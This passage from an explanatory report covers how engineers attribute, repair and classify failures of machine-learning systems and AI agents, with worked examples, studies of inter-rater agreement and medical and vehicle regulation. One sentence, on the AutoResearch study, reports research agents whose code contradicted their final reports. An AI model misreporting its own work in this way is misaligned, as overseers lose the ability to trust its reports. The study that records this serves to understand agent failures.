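Later methods improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to infer why an agent acted as it did, propose a minimal correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. The paper reported finding the right step in about 47 per cent of logs from automatically assembled systems and 29 per cent from hand-designed ones, compared with 17 and 12 per cent for its baseline. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on failures whose causes its developers established by replaying runs with corrections or deliberately inserting errors. The paper reported that this model outperformed much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18 per cent.

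These scores come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. A more lasting weakness of the first two studies is that the model predicts what a correction would have done, but nobody runs the corrected version. An engineer with the original tools and a copy of the environment can treat the model's answer as a suggestion and test it by replay.

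### When no single step is decisive

Suppose three agents prepare a payslip. The first looks up the tax threshold, the second calculates the pay and the third checks the result. In failure A, the first agent finds an old threshold and the third approves the payslip without noticing. In failure B, the first agent finds an old threshold and the second misreads the number of hours. An engineer replays each run 100 times with one error corrected, then with both corrected.

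| Version | Correct payslips in failure A | Correct payslips in failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing corrected | 6 | 4 |
| First error corrected | 71 | 7 |
| Second error corrected | 66 | 6 |
| Both corrected | 88 | 84 |

In failure A, either correction usually makes the run succeed, and the difference between 71 and 66 could easily be due to chance. Who&When would attribute the failure to the first agent because its error came first. That is a reasonable convention for a benchmark, which needs one answer per log, but it may lead developers to repair the wrong part of the system. A better checker could also catch mistakes unrelated to tax thresholds.

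Failure B has no decisive step under the definition, because correcting only one of the two errors still leaves the payslip wrong. An investigator who tries only one correction at a time might wrongly conclude that neither error mattered. Some of the bus company's pictures posed the same problem, because they needed both the angle and the brightness corrected.

The definition also depends on what counts as a correct action. If the checker could write out the right payslip regardless of what it knew, its step would be decisive in almost every failure. The replacement action should therefore be one the agent could have taken with the information and tools it had at that point. The checker could have looked up the threshold again, but it could not have known about an unrecorded hour of overtime.

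A corrected run may still fail by chance. In failure A, correcting the first error raised the success rate from 6 to 71 per cent, but a single replay would have had a 29 per cent chance of failing and making the correction look useless. Recording how much correcting each step changes the success rate is more informative than naming one step as the cause. Human annotators sometimes disagree about which step caused a failure, even when they have the same log.

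Waymo could also have prevented the 12 January violation at more than one point. Blaming only the earliest would focus attention on the car's uncertainty about the bus, and blaming only the last would focus it on the agent who answered "No". An accurate record would include both.

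## Choosing a repair and checking the diagnosis by its result

After finding the likely cause of a failure, an engineer chooses a repair that suits it. The result also tests the diagnosis, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause will often leave the failure in place. If the failure stops, the diagnosis could still be wrong. The repair may have worked for a reason nobody intended, or the failure may be so rare that it would not have recurred for a while anyway.

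### Matching the repair to the cause

| Repair | Cause it suits | Risk if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting missing cases | Coverage gap | The team pays for data while a design limit or a tilted camera goes on causing failures |
| Reweighting the training data | Covariate shift | The model gets better at cases that have not become more common, perhaps at the expense of others |
| Recalibrating the predicted probabilities | Label shift | Probabilities that were correct become wrong |
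| Retraining on recent data | Drift | The model learns any fault that the recent data contain |
| Changing the inputs or architecture | Design limit | A larger model fits the same inadequate data more closely |
| Narrowing the operational design domain | Any failure confined to avoidable conditions | Users lose a function that worked, and the failures continue elsewhere |
| Changing the surrounding process | Environment mismatch | An added check catches some wrong outputs and hides the fault behind them |

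Retraining on recent data can help with several causes, but it can do lasting damage if the data pipeline is broken. At the streaming service, a failed join recorded zero activity for 2,000 active users. Suppose the churn model gives users with no recorded activity a 40 per cent risk of leaving and everyone else a 5 per cent risk. On the broken records it predicts 1,550 departures among 10,000 users, but only 850 leave. A model retrained on those records lowers the risk for apparently inactive users to 17 per cent and predicts 850 departures, so the repair seems to have worked. When someone later fixes the join, the retrained model still gives inactive users a 17 per cent risk, although 40 per cent of them leave, so it predicts only about 620 departures.

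Recalibration can go wrong in a similar way. In the disease-screening example, the share of patients flagged fell from 13.5 to 6.7 per cent. A fall in prevalence from 10 to 2 per cent would explain this, and would call for lower predicted risks. But the drop would be the same if prevalence had stayed at 10 per cent and the model's sensitivity had fallen from 90 to 22 per cent, perhaps because a new scanner obscures the signs of disease. In that case, recalibrating would lower every patient's predicted risk when the model already misses most patients who have the disease. The hospital could find out which explanation is right by testing a random sample of patients for the disease without using the model.

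Narrowing the domain can stop failures even if nobody knows their cause. If the carmaker switches off the sign recogniser on rainy nights, the recogniser can't misread signs then, so the end of the failures doesn't show what caused them. The carmaker also has to make sure that the recogniser is off in those conditions and that the driver or another system takes over.

### How much a successful repair proves

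Before making a repair, the engineer should write down which cases should improve, by roughly how much, and which should stay the same. For a pipeline fault, the estimated repair gain provides such a prediction. If the wrong cases improve, the engineer has reason to doubt the diagnosis, even if the overall error falls.

A repair's result is stronger evidence for a diagnosis when the same result would be unlikely under a different cause. Suppose an engineer considers drift and a coverage gap equally likely. Retraining on recent data has a 90 per cent chance of curing the failure if the cause is drift, and a 60 per cent chance if it is a coverage gap, because the recent data happen to include some of the missing cases. A cure then raises the probability of drift only from 50 to 60 per cent, while no cure would lower it to 20 per cent. A more specific repair, such as correcting only the labels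 that a new rule has changed, might have the same 90 per cent chance of curing drift but only a 10 per cent chance of curing a coverage gap. Its success would then raise the probability of drift to 90 per cent.

Retraining usually changes several things at once, so an improvement afterwards rarely confirms one particular diagnosis. The new model is usually trained on newer and more data, with a different random seed and perhaps newer training code. The environment may also have changed between the two measurements. To separate these effects, the engineer can run the old model on the new cases and train a control model on the old data with the current code. The table gives an invented example.

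| Model | Test cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | February | 10.0% |
| Old model | April | 7.0% |
| Control, retrained on old data with current code | April | 6.5% |
| Retrained on recent data | April | 6.0% |

The team's dashboard would show a fall of 4 points after the repair. The old model also did better in April, so 3 of those points had nothing to do with the repair. The control accounts for another half point, which leaves half a point for the recent data. A component repaired after an unusually bad month is also likely to improve somewhat, because the next month would probably have been better anyway.

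### Runs without a failure

For a rare failure, the main evidence that a repair worked is often a run of encounters without one. If each encounter independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean encounters in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

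The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the formula to a component that failed once in 1,000 encounters before the repair.

| Clean encounters since the repair | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a run if nothing was repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

If a component failed about once in 1,000 encounters before the repair, 1,000 clean encounters afterwards are weak evidence that the repair worked. A clean run this long would occur 37 per cent of the time with nothing repaired, and it is compatible with a failure rate three times the old one. Showing that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, takes about 30,000 clean encounters. If one failure occurs in $n$ encounters after the repair, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from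 about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the team needs about 4,700 encounters instead of 3,000 to establish a limit of 1 in 1,000.

These figures assume that the encounters are independent and represent normal use. If a car passes the same 20 school-bus stops 50 times each, the 1,000 encounters may provide little more information than 20 independent ones.

### Incident counts and exposure

As with Waymo's school-bus incidents, a count of failures means little without the exposure, the number of opportunities for the failure to occur. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 12 school-bus incidents in the three months before a repair and 4 in the three months after it. The count has fallen by two thirds, but if school holidays cut the number of stopped buses the cars met from 40,000 to 10,000, the rate has risen from 3 to 4 per 10,000 encounters.

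Despite that rise, 16 incidents are too few to judge whether the repair helped or made things worse. If the rate had stayed the same, we would expect a fifth of them, or about three, in the second period, so the four that occurred could easily be chance.

The measure of exposure has to match the failure. Miles driven would be misleading here, because the cars may travel as far in the school holidays, when they meet hardly any school buses, as they do in term. Publicity can also change the count. If parents start reporting every violation after a news story, recorded incidents may rise while actual ones fall.

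### When the records omit the type of failure

An accurate count of failures can still support a claim that is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing an unsafe manoeuvre (a false negative). A detailed record gives the type of each failure, while a coarse one gives only the total.

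The assessment uses conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian assessor starts by assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. A conservative assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest confidence in the monitor consistent with those beliefs. In the example, the assessor is initially 90 per cent sure that the monitor fails no more than about once in nine billion decisions, and needs to be 95 per cent sure that it meets a chosen limit.

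Before any failure occurs, coarse and detailed records give the same result, because there are no failure types for the coarse record to leave out. After a single failure, the results can differ greatly. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. The table gives the approximate number of further correct decisions the assessor needs to regain 95 per cent confidence.

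| Record of the failure | Belief about minimum failure rates | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Type unknown | Either belief below | 10 billion |
| Type known | Each type has a tiny minimum rate | 10 trillion |
| Type known | Only the two types together have a minimum rate | No number is enough |

The coarse record, which omits the type of failure, makes recovery look a thousand times easier than it is, or possible when it is not. A monitor can have a very low total failure rate by making almost no false positives. If a monitor does produce a false positive, it is unlikely to be of that kind and more likely to be unreliable. An assessor who doesn't know the type of the failure can't take this into account.

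Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types consistent with the record and using the lowest resulting confidence. Two failures of unknown type require three calculations, because they could be two false positives, two false negatives or one of each.

They also relaxed the assumption that decisions are independent. The assessor's worst-case confidence first rose as the monitor made more correct decisions, but eventually fell towards zero, because a very long run without errors may come from a long stretch of easy conditions. More data of the same kind can't distinguish a reliable monitor from easy conditions, so a team has to record the conditions of each encounter as well as its result.

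Good records are also hard to make. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what the car would have done otherwise to judge whether braking was necessary. The study assumes that these judgements are correct. It also uses illustrative failure rates that are not linked to crashes, and its worst-case calculations will exaggerate the difference for many real monitors. The direction of the error still matters, because an engineer might expect vague records to lead to cautious conclusions.

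The results apply only between significant software updates, and a repair is often one, so the team can't simply add the clean record from before the repair to the record after it. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry over some earlier evidence if the update was an improvement, but the team is still trying to find out whether it was.

### Harm done by the repair

A repair can fix the reported failure and still make the component worse overall. Extra pictures cut the sign recogniser's error on rainy-night signs from 18 to 5 per cent. Suppose they also raised its error in other conditions from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent. Rainy nights make up 0.5 per cent of driving, so the overall error would rise from 2.08 to 2.11 per cent.

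Small losses of this kind are hard to detect. If the engineer tests the two versions on separate sets of ordinary pictures, each set needs about 160,000 pictures for a difference of 0.1 percentage points to reach two standard errors. Testing both versions on the same pictures takes only about 20,000 if one version is right and the other wrong on 0.5 per cent of them. This test also shows which signs the old version read correctly and the new one misreads.

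*TRACE* offers a way to analyse the harm when a team replaces an old model $Q$ with a model $\tilde Q$ trained on shifted data. It concerns the original population $P$, such as the existing patients of a hospital that has retrained its model on images from another hospital's scanners. If $R_P$ is the average loss on that population, then

$$\left|R_P(\tilde Q) - R_P(Q)\right| \le G_Q + D_{Q,\tilde Q} + G_{\tilde Q} + \mathrm{COSP}$$

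Each term limits one step between the old model's loss on the original population and the new model's loss on it.

| Term | What it compares | What a large value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| $G_Q$ | The old model's loss on the original population and on its training sample | Overfitting |
| $D_{Q,\tilde Q}$ | The old model's loss on its training sample and the new model's loss on its own | A shift in the data, unstable retraining or both |
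| $G_{\tilde Q}$ | The new model's loss on its training sample and on the new population | Overfitting |
| COSP, the covariate shift penalty | The new model's loss on the new and original populations | Inputs far from those of the original population |

The method further splits $D_{Q,\tilde Q}$ into the effect of new data on the old model and the effect of changing the model while holding the new data fixed. If the second effect is large, a gentler retraining procedure may help.

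For deciding whether to deploy the new model, *TRACE* uses a simpler score:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|f_Q(\tilde x_i) - f_{\tilde Q}(\tilde x_i)\right\| + L\,W$$

The first part is the average distance between the two models' outputs on $n$ new inputs. In the second part, $W$ measures how far the new inputs are from the old ones, and $L$ measures how strongly the new model's loss responds to small changes in its input. A higher score predicts more harm. The team can calculate the score without fresh labels from the original population.

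The main test used DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. The researchers adapted a model trained on photographs to recognise sketches, producing 20 candidate models, and counted a candidate as harmful if its loss on photographs rose by more than 0.13. By that standard, 55 per cent were harmful. The score separated them perfectly from the others, with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.98 for a baseline that used only the model's confidence. At the two other thresholds, the score and the baseline had the same AUC. The distance between old and new inputs was almost the same for every candidate, so the score depended almost entirely on how much the models' outputs differed. The test therefore provides little evidence that including the distance improves the score.

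In another experiment, researchers adapted the photograph model to paintings in five rounds and compared two policies for choosing which paintings to label. Under one policy, the distance between the models' outputs rose from 28 to 67. The researchers interpreted this as instability that harmed performance on photographs, but their measurements don't support that interpretation. Error on photographs changed less under this policy in every round, by 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points compared with 5.1 to 8.7 under the other.

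The inequality is also loose. In one artificial test with a severe shift, the upper bound was 21.5 and the actual change was 0.33. The bound limits only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. A repair that corrects many outputs will also raise the first part of the deployment score. The theory assumes covariate shift, so it offers no guarantee when correct answers have changed. A team that still has labelled cases from the original population should measure the harm directly by running both models on them.

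### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Medical device manufacturers need a regulator's authorisation for some software changes, which can delay a repair. A predetermined change control plan lets them seek that authorisation in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

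FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) contains the current recommendations for devices that use AI. A plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 version, which is final but nonbinding guidance, has sections on managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and updating devices.

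*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that a 2022 law explicitly authorised the FDA to accept predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which the agency had already allowed for some time. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Medmarc, 2026) reports that the FDA's separate guidance for devices without AI was still a draft in September 2026.

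In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published common principles for medical software. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) sets no legal requirements, but several of its recommendations would help any team check a repair:

- Set quantitative acceptance criteria before making the change.
- Check that the changed software still meets its earlier performance requirements.
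- Where relevant, test the changes together as well as one at a time.
- Don't deploy a change that fails its criteria.

Setting acceptance criteria in advance prevents a team from choosing a test after seeing that its repair passes it. IMDRF recommends giving a reason for each change, but a repair can meet performance criteria for a reason other than the one given, so meeting them doesn't show that the diagnosis was right. For example, the churn model retrained on broken records would have passed a check that compared predicted with actual departures on those records.

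A plan also covers only repairs that the manufacturer foresaw. IMDRF limits the changes to those within the device's original intended use. These could include retraining on newer data from the same patient population. If an investigation finds a cause that needs a repair outside the plan, the manufacturer may have to revise the plan, which will probably require a new authorisation.

For devices based on generative AI, the FDA has not yet decided how to handle such changes. In August 2026 it released a discussion paper to gather input on how manufacturers should evaluate, monitor and modify these devices over time. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the paper creates no new requirements and that formal guidance is still to come. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* describes one difficulty: many products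 rely on another company's model, which may change after the device is on the market. The manufacturer can't describe such an update in its plan unless the supplier announces it in advance.

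## How classification schemes differ and how far investigators agree

The cause an engineer reports for a failure depends on the classification scheme. Some schemes classify developers' mistakes, while others classify sources of uncertainty or steps in development. Two investigators can therefore assign different causes to the same failure even if they agree on the facts. Investigators using the same scheme can also disagree, and several studies have measured how often they do.

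### Mistakes, uncertainties and development steps

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) count a problem as a fault only if a neural-network component does its task inadequately because someone made a mistake while developing or training it. They examined 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow, of which only 149 concerned faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 descriptions. The resulting taxonomy has 92 specific faults under five headings: the model, the format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors and the use of programming interfaces.

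The interviews and the online items revealed different faults. Poor training data came up 60 times in the interviews but only twice online. Problems with programming interfaces came up 20 times online and never in the interviews. Developers can post an error message on a forum and get an answer, but they can't get better data that way. A taxonomy built only from online items would have made coverage gaps look rare.

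The researchers then asked 21 other people which of 15 categories they had encountered. Each of 13 categories had been encountered by at least half of the respondents, and 95 per cent of respondents had encountered problems with training data. This is good evidence that the categories describe real problems, but the researchers didn't test whether two developers would put the same failure in the same category.

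Kläs describes a classification of uncertainty into three layers that he and Vollmer proposed in 2018. Model fit is the error that remains when a model receives good inputs within its scope. Data quality covers the additional error from poor inputs, and scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is used within its intended scope. Kläs treats concept drift as a problem of scope compliance. All three kinds of uncertainty can exist even if nobody has made a mistake.

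*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) lists failures by the development step in which they arise. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an established industrial method in which a team goes through a process and records what could go wrong at each step. The machine-learning version covers eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment. The team rates each possible failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the ratings to set priorities. Suppose a team rates outdated data 8, 5 and 6, which gives 240. A drift monitor that lowers the last rating to 2 would reduce the product to 80, although the data would still go out of date just as often. Schmitt and colleagues had not yet demonstrated the method's benefits on an example project.

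### The same aged model in each scheme

Suppose developers finish collecting pictures for a sign recogniser in December 2016 and start selling it in January 2018. It later misreads a redesigned sign. The table compares a redesign in 2017, when the developers could still have added new pictures before launch, with one in 2019.

| Scheme | Sign redesigned in 2017 | Sign redesigned in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
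| Humbatova and colleagues | A fault, probably "low quality training data" | No fault, unless somebody also made a mistake in development |
| Kläs and Vollmer | Scope compliance | Scope compliance |
| ML FMEA | Outdated data (steps 1 to 3) | Missing feedback or delayed updates (step 11) |
| Coverage gap, drift, design limit or environment mismatch | Drift | Drift |

The recogniser makes the same error in both cases, and training it on pictures of the new sign would probably fix it. The taxonomy from Humbatova and colleagues separates the two cases because it depends on whether a developer made a mistake. It has no category for changes after release, so a company using it for incident statistics would record no fault for the 2019 redesign. With the ML FMEA, the company would examine its process for updating the model. An engineer using the scheme from Kläs and Vollmer might add a check that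 warns when the model is used outside its intended period.

To repair this recogniser and stop the next one from degrading over time in the same way, a company needs one label for the cause and another for the step at which somebody could have intervened. For failures of software agents, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, record whether responsibility lies with the agent, external conditions or both, and separately label the mechanism, the stage of work and the capability involved. For example, if an outside service returns an error and the agent ignores the message and keeps repeating the request, the failure belongs to the agent. If the request was valid but the service had changed, the failure is external.

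### The dispute over the word "fault"

Humbatova and colleagues use "fault" only for the result of a human mistake. Myllyaho and colleagues call machine-learning systems inherently faulty and use the word even where nobody has made a mistake. Avižienis and colleagues do too, defining a fault as anything judged to be the cause of an error.

The narrower usage makes responsibility clearer because it counts only a person's mistake as a fault. But it leaves out failures that nobody could have prevented, and it gives people a reason to deny that a fault exists. The broader usage lets an investigator name a cause before anyone has settled who is to blame. However, developers may use it to excuse avoidable mistakes, such as carelessly labelling training pictures, on the grounds that all models make errors.

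The two usages can also lead to different targets. Suppose a recogniser is allowed to miss at most 200 of 100,000 stop signs. Version A misses 150, including 40 because somebody mislabelled training pictures. Version B misses 250, but a careful review finds no mistake in its development. A team that aimed only to eliminate human mistakes would reject version A and accept version B. A team that looked only at the failure rate would accept version A and reject version B, and would have no reason to correct version A's labels.

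Myllyaho and colleagues argue that a more accurate model can prevent only some errors, so the rest of the system has to tolerate those that remain. They cite an electric vehicle whose software limits speed and steering angle regardless of what the learned controller outputs. This affects responsibility even under the narrower definition, because designing a car as if its recogniser will never miss a sign is a mistake, even if nobody is at fault for a single miss.

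Investigators would disagree much less if they recorded the cause of a failure separately from whether somebody could have avoided it. The responsibility label from Li and colleagues is useful, but it identifies which part of the system was responsible, not whether a person made an avoidable mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

Investigators who share a scheme may still apply it differently. The usual measure of agreement between two people is Cohen's kappa:

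$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to groups of more than two.

Suppose two engineers sort 100 failures into four categories and agree on 70. If each puts 50 failures in the largest category, 20 in each of the next two and 10 in the last, they would agree on 34 by chance, and kappa is 0.36/0.66, or about 0.55. If each instead puts 85 in one category and 5 in each of the others, they would agree on 73 by chance, and the same 70 agreements give a kappa of about −0.11.

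Raw agreement in the study by Humbatova and colleagues is hard to interpret because much of it may have been about which items to discard. Labels conflicted on only 111 of the 1,059 online items (about 10 per cent), but 910 of the 1,059 turned out not to concern faults specific to deep learning.

MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues (2025), has a reported kappa of 0.88, one of the highest. Six experts studied seven systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. The researchers developed the taxonomy through repeated tests of agreement, so people who had only the written definitions might agree less.

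Later studies have tested similar judgements:

- *Repair or Resample?* (2026) selected four categories based on MAST. Three people practised on examples, then independently chose the main category for each failure.
- Li and colleagues checked agreement between people on 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from published research.
- *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) had four experts judge, among other things, grounding, which concerns whether agents confirmed information with one another before relying on it.
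- *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) assigned 156 incidents in services that run AI models to four broad root causes. The researchers then labelled 31 of the incidents again.

| Study | What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause | 0.89 |
| Cemri and colleagues | Failure mode | 0.88 |
| Li and colleagues, published research | Responsibility | 0.79 |
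| Li and colleagues, published research | Failure type | 0.72 |
| Li and colleagues, GitHub | Responsibility | 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues, GitHub | Failure type | 0.65 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Main category | 0.62 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Grounding | 0.40 |

The table can't be used to rank the schemes, because these studies used different cases and categories. It does show that another team using categories derived from MAST may not reach the same high agreement. In 74 per cent of cases in *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators chose exactly the same point at which to intervene.

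Clear rules seem to help raters agree. In an early trial by Li and colleagues, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent interpretation. In the study of AI services, raters first labelled about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Kappa was later 0.89, but that figure comes from only 31 incidents, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00.

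The available evidence also affects how easily failures can be judged. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labeled 50 runs in which agents carried out research tasks. Failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the final report, were easier to judge than those that required an opinion on how the agent reasoned about its work. The researchers are therefore less confident in their findings about how deeply the agents thought and how well they adapted.

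Perfect agreement can also be weak evidence. Bajaj and an engineer at Meta independently put 20 incidents into the same classes. If the true rate of disagreement were 14 per cent, 20 agreements in a row would still occur about 5 per cent of the time. In a borderline incident involving a Waymo car, both chose their class because the named cause was a coverage gap in the evaluation data. Since the cause was already named, their agreement doesn't show that they would have found the same cause from the original evidence.

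Translating between schemes creates further disagreement. Li and colleagues matched their 65 failure types to the 14 modes in MAST. In a random sample of 50 failures, this matching left 33 without a counterpart in MAST, while inspecting each failure individually left 39. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of only about 0.32. A company that combines statistics from two schemes by matching category names could therefore misclassify many failures.

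### Several plausible causes in one log

Finding the step that caused a failure is often harder than choosing a broad category. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 184 failure logs for the Who&When benchmark. The work took 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per log. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed those cases until they agreed.

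*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also accepted a label only once all three annotators agreed, so the unanimity of its final labels does not measure how often the annotators agreed at first.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements between its experts. Three experts independently examined 289 logs, marked every step they thought had caused the failure and described what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about the step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, two analysts blame different steps because one expects the agents to search the web first, while the other considers it acceptable to start with code.

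In and colleagues conclude that a failure can have several valid explanations. They also argue that language models scored poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one answer. Their argument is partly convincing, because the step an analyst blames depends on what the analyst considers a correct action. But replaying a run with one step corrected at a time, as in the payslip example, can settle some disagreements. The experts worked from logs, and they might have disagreed less if they could have tested their explanations.

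In and colleagues rank steps by the share of experts who marked them. An engineer can use this ranking to decide which corrections to replay first. A step that only one expert marked may still be worth testing, because agreement does not prove that an explanation is right.

### Known and possible causes in public databases

People who classify incidents from public reports usually have much less evidence. The AI Incident Database collects such reports, and *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes a scheme for labelling them. An annotator first records the system's goal, which is usually clear from the report, then the technology it used, and finally the technical cause of the failure. Reports often lack technical detail, so annotators also use general technical knowledge and the labels of similar past incidents. They mark each technical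 cause as known or possible.

Guesses based on earlier labels can make a common cause look even more common, so anyone estimating how common a cause is should count the known cases separately. Suppose investigators have established the causes of 10 driving incidents, and 7 were due to drift. If annotators then label another 90 poorly documented incidents as possible drift, 97 of the 100 will appear to be due to drift. Even the known cases may not be typical, because investigators are more likely to examine serious accidents.

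*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Two people independently labelled 150 of them, and their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. Reports may describe the harm in more detail than the technology, which would explain the difference.

Investigators sometimes disagree more about harm than about other aspects of an incident. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) presents a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three people labelled five incidents for the study and disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Five incidents are weak evidence about harm in general, but the result suggests that expertise affects agreement. The study also tried using ChatGPT to label incidents. On a measure of overlap between sets of labels, its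 agreement with the human coders was about 0.55, compared with an average of 0.71 among the humans.

### Recording a cause so that others can check it

A useful incident record contains the inputs, outputs and software versions needed to replay the incident. It should also explain how the investigators reached their conclusion. The table gives an invented example for the sign recogniser.

| Entry | Example |
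|---|---|
| Failure | Version 4.2 read a redesigned 30 sign as 80 on 3 May 2019 |
| Proposed cause | Drift, defined as a change after data collection ended in December 2016 |
| Evidence | The recogniser reads 196 of 200 old signs correctly, but only 12 of 200 new ones |
| Other causes tested | Correcting the camera angle made no difference |
| Remaining doubt | Nobody has yet retrained the model with pictures of the new sign |
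| Status | Probable |
| Avoidability | The authorities announced the redesign in January 2019, but the company had no process for adding new signs |
| Independent judgements | One engineer chose drift, and another chose a coverage gap |

The two engineers should record their judgements before they discuss the case. They may disagree only because one of them counted every sign missing from the training data as a coverage gap. If the record contained only their final answer, the company wouldn't know that its definitions needed to be clearer.

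Official reporting rules differ in how much they require a company to know about the cause of an incident. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, as amended in 2025, covers certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at impact or in the 30 seconds before it. The company doesn't have to decide first whether the system caused the crash. The data can include a stationary robotaxi that another driver hit from behind, so the number of reports doesn't show how often automated systems failed.

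Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Once the duty applies to a provider, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The link can be indirect, as when a system's wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for some cases, including deaths.

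The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining a learned component could have that effect if the provider doesn't keep the old version, because nobody could then replay the incident on the model that failed.
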